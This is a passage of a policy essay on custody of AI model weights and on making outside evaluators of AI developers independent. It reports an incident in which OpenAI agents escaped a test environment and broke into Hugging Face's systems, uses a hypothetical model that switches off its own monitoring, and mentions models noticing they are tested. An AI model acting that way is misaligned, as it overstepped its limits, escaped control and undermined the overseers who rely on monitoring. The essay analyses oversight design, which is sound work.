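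### Releasing keys only to approved hardware

A custodian can avoid handing the developer a reusable key by sending it to a chip instead. This relies on attestation, the signed hardware reports that could also help to verify training jobs. The key would travel as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only that chip can read.
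2. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it.
3. The custodian checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved programs.
4. If the program is on the list, the custodian encrypts the key to the weights for that one chip and sends it.
5. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, runs the program and releases only the answers.

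Unlike secret sharing alone, this lets the developer run the model without being able to copy it or train it further, provided the approved program only answers questions. The custodian never needs to see the weights, and it could split its authority among several parties, so that a chip would receive the key only after two of three had signed.

Engineers have built parts of a system for keeping model weights with someone other than the developer. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for AI chips in small devices. The developer encrypts a model with a random key and sends the key in a form that only the secure part of one device can open. The device never writes the key to its shared memory. In 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security built a demonstration in which a model's owner leases it to a borrower it doesn't trust. The model ran on the borrower's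 machines, but the owner could measure how much the borrower used it and switch it off, according to the institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). The demonstration used ordinary Intel processors, and the institute cautioned that its speed and known attacks on the hardware might make it unusable as it stood.

The trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute came closest to shared control. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic loaded a model into a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, and the institute loaded biology questions. Each side could veto any computation. Anthropic could read the institute's test code but not its questions, and the institute couldn't see the weights. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

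But the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the questions were public too. GPT-2 has at most 1.5 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights is more than 600 times larger. Beers and Toner think the basic research is done but the largest models would need significant engineering work. OpenMined estimated that shared control through enclaves could be ready for production in two to three years.

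In the *Tessera* design and the Future of Life Institute's demonstration, the model's owner keeps a copy and uses the hardware to protect it from someone else. A custody scheme has to protect the model from the owner as well. This is hard after training, when the developer may already have an unencrypted copy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes using sealed security processors, like those described earlier, to encrypt weights before they leave each chip. The encryption might allow only certain other chips to decrypt them.

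Existing chips aren't secure enough for this. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable governments, find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to keep their memory private. Manufacturers also don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks, which matters if the developer owns the building. And current designs don't stop someone from combining approved programs to smuggle out data that none of them would release alone.

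### Splitting the model itself

Another option is to split the model so that no single party holds all of it. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes that two parties each hold some of a network's layers. One party runs the input through the first layer and sends the result to the other, who finishes the calculation. In training, the corrections travel back the same way. Either party can stop the model by refusing to do its part.

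But a party with most of the layers may be able to retrain the rest. Martic and colleagues tested this by training image-recognition and game-playing networks, resetting one layer, and measuring how much of the original training it took to restore performance. The amount depended much more on the missing layer's type and position than on its number of weights, which made little difference. Networks with "residual connections", which let data skip past layers, were easier to repair, and today's large language models have such connections. The measurements are only upper limits on the training needed, since an attacker might find a faster method. A party that holds a tenth of the weights may therefore have much less than a tenth of the control over the model.

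Cryptography could give firmer guarantees by letting computers calculate with encrypted numbers, or with numbers split between parties. Martic and colleagues estimate that the first method needs more than 1,000 times as much computation and the second more than 24 times as much. At 24 times, a $100 million training run would cost $2.4 billion. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists splitting, encrypted calculation and trusted hardware as possible routes to shared control, but notes that little work exists on splitting.

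In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) explore ways for many participants to train and serve a large network together without any of them ever having the full set of weights. The method is meant for decentralised groups, and a developer that owned all the machines would still have all the pieces of the weights.

### Proving that a file still exists

Custody schemes are mostly designed to prevent a model from being used, but a developer might also delete a model that could incriminate it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Outsiders can't check whether it is keeping this promise, but a fingerprint of the weights and regular tests could let them do so without receiving a copy.

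The developer would divide the file into blocks and register a short fingerprint that depends on all of them. Every month, it would have to prove that it still had 460 blocks selected by an unpredictable public number, such as a lottery result. If 1% of the blocks were missing, the test would detect the loss 99% of the time. The developer would first add spare data from which it could rebuild a few missing blocks, so that smaller losses would be harmless. Some versions of the test reveal nothing about the contents. Storing a model costs perhaps a few hundred dollars a year, and the cryptography is well established, but frontier developers haven't adopted this method.

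Someone has to confirm at the start that the registered file is the real model, because the test would be useless if the developer registered a file of random numbers. An evaluator with the right access could do this while testing the model. That would also make it harder for a developer to have an early, weak version tested and then release a stronger one, because the fingerprints of the two versions wouldn't match. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the developer made a harmless correction or trained the model for months more. The test also shows only that a copy exists, not how many others there are.

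### What investment advisers may do with clients' money

A long-standing rule in American financial regulation generally requires investment advisers with access to clients' money to keep it with a "qualified custodian", such as a bank or broker. The adviser decides what to buy, and the custodian holds the assets and keeps its own record of them.

One weakness of the rule was that some advisers were qualified custodians themselves and could hold their own clients' assets, although the Investment Adviser Association (2009) told regulators that independent custodians held the vast majority. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, managed his clients' accounts and supposedly held their securities too, so the account statements that reassured them came from his own firm. According to Reinhart's *SEC Amends Custody Rules for Registered Investment Advisers*, the Securities and Exchange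 Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, cited his fraud when it proposed stricter rules. The SEC's final rules (2010) added several checks, most of which have an obvious counterpart for AI.

| Custody rule for advisers | Possible counterpart for model weights |
|---|---|
| Custodians send statements straight to clients at least every quarter; advisers can no longer send their own instead | The custodian reports every decryption straight to a regulator |
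| An independent accountant checks the assets once a year without warning | Inspectors make surprise visits to machines that hold decrypted weights |
| If the custodian is the adviser or a related company, an accountant subject to federal inspection must also report on its controls | A custodian with a stake in the developer faces an extra audit |

The SEC chose not to ban investment advisers from acting as custodians, but it made that arrangement more burdensome, partly to encourage them to use independent custodians. An AI law could similarly let cloud companies hold the weights of related developers under stricter rules, but it would need a broad definition of "related". Amazon's minority stake in Anthropic would probably not count under a test based on control.

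Developers would no doubt object that reports on their models would expose trade secrets. Commenters raised a similar objection to the SEC about clients' privacy. The SEC decided that the value of direct statements substantially outweighed this concern, and that contracts could limit what custodians did with the information. Of the more than 1,300 letters it received, about 1,100 were form letters or close copies from smaller advisory firms. Developers are far fewer than investment advisers but have more money to spend on lobbying.

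The SEC admitted that no set of rules would prevent all fraud. Its custody rules work as well as they do partly because stolen money leaves a shortfall, which a client may notice by comparing the custodian's statement with the adviser's. Stealing model weights leaves no such shortfall, because, as SecurityWeek points out, a skilled intruder could copy them without altering the original, and the owner might never know. A developer could also copy its own model before handing it to the custodian, and the custodian's records would still look correct.

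### Keeping copies inside

If nobody can detect a copy afterwards, a custody scheme has to stop anyone from making one. The standard reference on this is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identify 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also define five security levels. Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the ordinary operations of leading spy agencies, and SL5 the operations those agencies care about most.

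Thiergart and colleagues try to work out what SL5 would require, assuming an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated rooms of computers that run only software the developer has tested and signed. Two authorised people would have to approve sensitive operations. Hardware would also limit how much data could leave, so that even a thief who defeated every other defence would take too long to get the weights out.

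The limit depends on how much the model is used. A one-terabyte model would take more than three years to leave through a connection carrying 10 kilobytes a second. That rate allows roughly 2,000 words a second, which might be enough for a research team. A public chatbot with a million people reading answers at once, at 200 characters a second each, would send out 200 megabytes a second. A terabyte could leave at that rate in under an hour and a half. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the weights to be much larger than the necessary outputs, so it would protect a secret internal model far better than a popular product.

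The measures protect the developer from spies, but they don't stop the developer itself from misusing the weights. Both people who approve an operation could be its employees and answer to the same boss. US government guidance on two-person approval recommends rotating the pairs to reduce the risk of collusion, but a chief executive can give orders to every pair. Giving one of the two approvals to an outside custodian would address this and take little extra engineering, because the enclave already has to wait for a second person.

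### New versions and daily work

Training repeatedly produces new versions of a model's weights. A developer that saved a copy every hour for 90 days would have 2,160 of them, and many of the later ones would be nearly as capable as the finished model. Chips that encrypted all the data leaving them would protect all 2,160 copies automatically. With ordinary chips, the custodian would depend on the developer to identify the files that mattered.

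A developer could also rebuild much of a locked model's ability without access to its weights by training another model, either on the locked model's answers or using what its staff had learned. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a team's know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. That know-how can't be held in escrow, so the computing records described earlier would have to reveal the new training run.

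Researchers need to work with the weights, too. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, though this is becoming less common. Under the SL5 draft, researchers couldn't write and run code interactively in the same part of the network as the weights. Every program would have to be tested and signed before it ran there, and most experiments would run elsewhere on the network.

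An outside custodian who approved each use would slow the work further. If 200 researchers each made five requests a day and each request took five minutes to review, the custodian would need about ten full-time reviewers, who would probably approve nearly everything. It makes more sense for the custodian to approve a standard set of programs in advance and review only unusual requests, such as those to move the weights, remove safeguards or release the model.

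Under that compromise the custodian controls only release, so the developer can still use the model internally, which may be where much of the danger lies. Thiergart and colleagues design their standard mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose best models would be worth more for improving their successors than for serving customers. To have a say over internal use, the custodian would need to control which programs ran in the enclave and employ staff who understood what those programs did.

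### Thieves and governments

Every custodian with a complete copy gives thieves another target. Suppose that each site storing a model has a 2% chance of theft in a year. If a developer and three escrow agents all held usable copies, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 8%. If the agents instead held shares of the decryption key, and any two shares could unlock the weights, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the developer's own 2%. That 2% would remain because the weights have to be decrypted wherever the model runs.

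Custodians would probably need their own government's help to protect weights from foreign governments. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's conclusion that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government assistance. The paper also predicts that the American government will seek more control over AI development as it recognises the military stakes. A custodian that relied on a government for security clearances and protection against spies would find it hard to refuse that government the keys. If all the holders were American companies, a single law could compel them all to hand over their shares, so the two-of-three rule would not stop the government.

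Forethought proposes spreading both the weights and the power to shut down data centres among the founding countries. Sharing the power to shut down brings back the problem of lockouts. If any one of the nine countries could stop the project alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so for a bad reason, the project would face a 37% chance of a wrongful shutdown. Requiring two countries to agree would cut this to 7%, but a country that had discovered something alarming would have to convince another before it could stop the project.

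## Who appoints, pays and informs the evaluator

A custodian deciding whether to unlock a model for release will usually have to rely on an evaluator's report on whether the model is dangerous. The developer can influence that report because it often chooses the evaluator, and may also pay it, decide what it can see and remove passages before publication. The evaluator's staff may own shares in the developer or hope to work there. The evaluator's independence depends on all of these things, and an arrangement can be strict about one and lax about the others.

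### How a developer can bend a finding

Suppose a new model tries to switch off its own monitoring in one of every 200 long tasks, and the developer would prefer to keep this secret.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick the one least likely to report a problem. Suppose five firms could do the work, and their chances of recognising and reporting the behaviour, if it appears in their tests, are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. A firm picked at random would have a 70% chance on average. A developer who knows the firms' reputations can pick the one with a 50% chance, even if everyone at that firm is honest. The other firms will also notice who gets the work, which may give them a reason to be less strict.

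In this example, access matters even more than the choice of firm. If the developer allows enough time and computing for 1,000 tasks, the behaviour has a 99.3% chance of turning up at least once. With 50 tasks the chance is 22%. So the public has about a 70% chance of hearing about the problem if a randomly chosen firm runs 1,000 tasks, and an 11% chance if the weakest firm runs 50. Replacing the weakest firm with the best would raise the 11% to 20%, while letting the weakest firm run 1,000 tasks would raise it to 50%.

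More tests can't always make up for a lack of access to a model's internal activity. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied how many questions they could ask, how large they were and how much of the target model's internal activity they could read. When the auditors estimated whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, extra questions and a larger auditor helped more than internal access. Internal access was decisive when they had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input. When they had to catch lies by four large language models, a single layer of internal activity gave most of the benefit. The faked-answer task used only small classifiers, so its result may not carry over to frontier models, but it concerns the case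 that matters most for collusion, in which the developer may be lying.

Developers have also tended to give evaluators the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough because a model can do damage inside the company long before release, the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, and a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo, a British evaluator, does embedded work itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the first two points are hard to dispute.

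Payment can influence an evaluator even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. If a developer supplies half of an evaluator's budget, the evaluator's managers know that a harsh report could lose them that money. An evaluator that takes no money from the developer is more independent, but it still needs the developer's permission to do its next study.

The developer can also let the evaluator publish its conclusion but remove the number that supports it. A reader who learns only that the model "sometimes" interferes with its monitoring can't tell whether this happens in one task in 200 or one in a million. Some of these cuts will be legitimate, since details of how a company trains its models may be trade secrets, but the same details may also be the best evidence of a risk.

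Finally, the tester has to decide whether the model was trying to switch off its monitoring or had just made a mistake. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or refute. Much therefore depends on the tester's judgement, so the tester's interests matter. For example, a tester with $2 million of the developer's shares would lose $200,000 if the report lowered the share price by 10%.

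### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before autumn 2026, outsiders saw mostly what a developer decided to show them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the non-public evidence it used was existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered one month.

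In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a repository of AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms of the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, which investigated, accepts no payment for its risk assessments but does accept free access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI therefore couldn't use fees to influence METR, but it had a great deal of control over what METR saw and published.

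The breach led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to promise in September that evaluators would work inside the company, and led Sam Altman of OpenAI to promise them "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks over the details, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what these evaluators published. The parties also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

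On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six work separately even from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects, and that the company will generally consider sharing architecture for a strong enough reason.

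Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Only METR is in the top tier, and the others have weaker terms. Evaluators in the lowest tier can do only narrow investigations and need permission to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can dispute. Anthropic may be right to want some experience with a new evaluator before giving it more freedom, but this gives the evaluator a reason to please Anthropic while it waits to move up a tier.

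Anthropic asks in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Few embedded evaluators could fully meet the operational condition, since Anthropic provides their laptops, logins and desks.

METR soon had to use its right to discuss redactions. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than silence because readers know how much is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for what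 the missing evidence supports.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developer's controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor training, mostly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

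All four are getting much less than employee-like access, and some have said so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. Transluce has six weeks and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves individual staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

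Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The team can still use an employee's remark to decide where to look. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm the remark and the team can't find the records, Apollo can publish at most that OpenAI declined.

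Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which seems to me the more serious criticism. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might buy it.

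### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

In all these arrangements the developer could have offered less. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a legal minimum. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and the House sent it to two committees in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on larger companies. A developer that over the past three years has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Neither firm could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The report would have to disclose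 individual auditors' conflicts of interest, but the bill has no rule disqualifying auditors who have them.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. Its job would be wider than the auditor's, because it would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally.

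Both tests require revenue as well as spending, so, like Sanders's bill, they would not cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell.

The table compares these two proposals with three of the arrangements already in place.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Who controls the report | Staff and company ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody pays METR | Nearly what the company's risk staff see | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Team works apart from METR's other Anthropic projects |
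| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Terms still open in September 2026 | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators | Belongs to Accenture, which helps clients to deploy AI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody pays Transluce | A few models, selected tests and records | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on internal-only models | OpenAI screens staff for conflicts |
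| Annual auditor, FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Everything reasonably necessary | Developer publishes a redacted copy | No financial interest between the firms |
| IVO, FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Unredacted records, systems and staff | Government gets the full report, the public a redacted one | Must show independence from the AI industry |

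The bill is strongest on publication. An IVO would have to report at least every six months, and the Commerce Department would receive the report at the same time as the developer. The developer could redact only the public copy, and the department could rule on whether the developer had removed too much. Under these rules, a government official could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment.

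It is weaker on selection, because developers would still choose their IVO. The Commerce Department could withdraw an IVO's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That should discourage lax assessments, but it also gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable weakness and leave the developer to sort them out. The department could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the surprise second test that Kofman and Lawarrée's theory suggests.

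The loss of a licence may be the only serious penalty that an IVO faces for carelessness. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take the work without some such protection. But it also gives an IVO less to lose, so, as in the earlier bribery example, keeping the IVO honest takes a larger reward.

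An IVO would also have a lot of discretion. Under the bill, a model is safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model meets this standard, so it would be difficult to prove that a lenient assessor had done anything wrong.

Regulations due within 180 days would set the conflict-of-interest rules, which could be hard to write. If "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" excludes any company that earns money from deploying AI, Accenture would probably not qualify. If it excludes anyone who accepts free computing from a developer, METR would probably not qualify either, unless it changed how it works.

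### Who could stop a release

An evaluator's report has more force if somebody can act on it. The official texts and company proposals differ widely on this.

| Text | Whom it covers | Outside evaluation | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large companies | Annual audit, plus an IVO for the largest | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
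| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Regular reviews by evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the department asks |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier developers, with no exact threshold | Government test before release and an annual private audit | Nobody |
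| White House accord | Companies that signed | A pledge to work with outside evaluators | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Models above 10^25 operations | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large companies | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | Nobody |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. This means a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a weapon or a model escaping control. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, effective as soon as the developer received the order. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, puts the civil penalty for disobeying at up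 to $10 million, with possible criminal charges.

Lesser dangers would follow a slower process. The developer would have 14 days to answer the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to comment on the answer. The developer would have to send everything to the government within 30 days of the original report. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for missing these steps. It would not itself fine them for rejecting the advice, although the department's regulations could require them to fix certain problems.

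Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which would also give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The casualty and damage thresholds are about the same as in the FRONTIER Act, and the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from politically motivated orders, but the government would need to persuade the judge quickly, probably with technical evidence that the developer disputes.

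OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test every frontier model before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could release its model if the test overran its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore have almost no effect. Khan also objects that the blueprint's annual audit would check only whether a developer followed its own framework. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit has the same limit, which is why the IVO matters.

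The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Each company can still choose its own evaluator under this pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its four embedded projects support the pledge.

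The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models. It exempts models that resemble ones already shown to be safe enough, and developers that search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption gives the supply of evaluators legal as well as practical importance. The Commission can do its own evaluations and, under the Act, can restrict a model or order its recall.

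American states mostly require disclosure. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger a mandatory report under California's SB 53, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly and excludes some behaviour during evaluations. Another California bill, SB 813, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a state-accredited private body. It failed in 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Their certificates would help a company in court but wouldn't fully shield it. Virginia is studying the idea.

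### Money and people

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit that had written less than a year earlier that each of its main projects could make excellent use of about $5 million. Under the partnership described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, so Anthropic's share alone averages at least $200 million a year. The money is meant to build evaluation capacity in general, but much of that capacity will be in a firm that Anthropic chose and is paying. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

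Donations avoid a direct link between an evaluator's pay and its findings, but evaluators also have to consider where donors' money comes from. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, takes no money from corporations, including frontier developers, according to its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Donations from individuals are harder to decide on. Anthropic's stock market listing has made some of its employees and early investors very rich, and some will probably want to give money to AI safety. An evaluator that accepted their shares would have a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

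Qualified evaluators are probably scarcer than the money to pay them. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. Putting two separate teams of six inside each would take 60 people and, at $500,000 per person including overheads, cost $30 million a year. The new funding committed to METR could cover that for more than two years. But those 60 people would need to understand frontier training well, and the best place to learn it is at a frontier developer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and so did Miles Brundage, who leads a new institute for AI auditing.

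There are also so few evaluators that some fill several roles. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Apollo did research with OpenAI before it became one of the company's assessors. These ties are not improper, and they are partly how these groups became good at their work, but a regulator who asked METR's advice about a developer that METR had already cleared would not get a second opinion.

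In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a profession of auditors with deep, confidential access to a whole company, including its computing, decision records and staff. The auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, which would stop developers from shopping for a friendly firm. Staff would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as a regulator set up after the Enron scandal supervises American accountants, and could revoke their accreditation.

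The paper also grades audits by how much they can prove. Level 1 describes the best current practice, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2, the near-term goal for leading developers, requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The paper considers levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so even a scrupulous auditor can't do this today.

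Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain business if governments adopted the plan. The paper leaves open who should pay, but calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Its waiting periods would at first exclude many of the people who know a developer's systems best, for example if former OpenAI staff could not audit OpenAI for two years. A sensible compromise might let them advise the audit team without signing its conclusions.

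### Other ways to choose and pay

The simplest change would be for a regulator to choose the evaluator. In the earlier example, a random draw raises the chance of a report from 50% to 70%, and a firm that reported a problem wouldn't have to worry about losing the developer's business. Field experiments with auditors in other industries have tested this kind of change. The FRONTIER Act would already create a list of licensed IVOs, so Congress would only have to let the Commerce Department assign them.

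A regulator that assigns evaluators at random needs enough qualified firms to draw from. If only three could examine a frontier developer and two had ties to it, the regulator would have no choice. Developers would also have to show their most valuable secrets to people they hadn't picked, perhaps a firm that had worked for a rival the month before. And the regulator might favour lenient evaluators if the government cared more about beating China than about safety. Even so, assignment seems worthwhile once there are five or six qualified firms, because it costs little and removes the developer's easiest way of getting a lenient report.

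Under a pooled fund, each developer would pay a levy and an independent board would distribute the money to evaluators. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would raise $68 million a year, nearly as much as METR raised in half a year. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of running the register.

The fund would break the link between one developer and one evaluator, but developers as a group would still want lenient evaluations. If they had seats on the board or could stop contributing, the fund could become as dependent on them as an auditor is on the company that hires it. A compulsory levy under a government-appointed board would be safer. It still wouldn't determine what evaluators can see, and a well-funded evaluator limited to 50 test runs would do no better than a poorly funded one with the same limit.

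If governments did the testing, developers would neither choose nor pay their evaluators. Khan thinks that, with so few frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private evaluation industry from scratch. Governments also have classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers, and they can punish a developer for withholding information. Jayapal's framework would have the government do the testing.

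But the agencies don't yet have the staff, model access or methods. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, which would be quick but would let those companies help design their own tests. Governments also buy AI for their armed forces and want their national industry to succeed, so a government laboratory can come under pressure too. Fathom argues that competing private verifiers will keep up with the technology better than fixed government rules. That is plausible for methods, but verifiers chosen by developers may also compete to be easy to deal with. Using both private evaluators and a government laboratory is probably better than using either alone, with the private evaluators doing the routine work and the laboratory running the surprise second tests.

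The last alternative replaces the hired auditor with an insurer. AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient with a dangerous model would have to pay from its own capital when the model caused harm. By contrast, a careless IVO under the FRONTIER Act would mostly risk its licence.

Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the insurer's policy covers $5 billion. The insurer expects to pay out $5 million a year. Inspections that halved the risk would reduce expected damage by $50 million a year but save the insurer only $2.5 million, so it would refuse to spend $10 million on them. The government could require more cover, but few insurers could provide it, and if the government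 guaranteed the rest, insurers would again have little reason to reduce the risk. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some insurers would rather not cover them.

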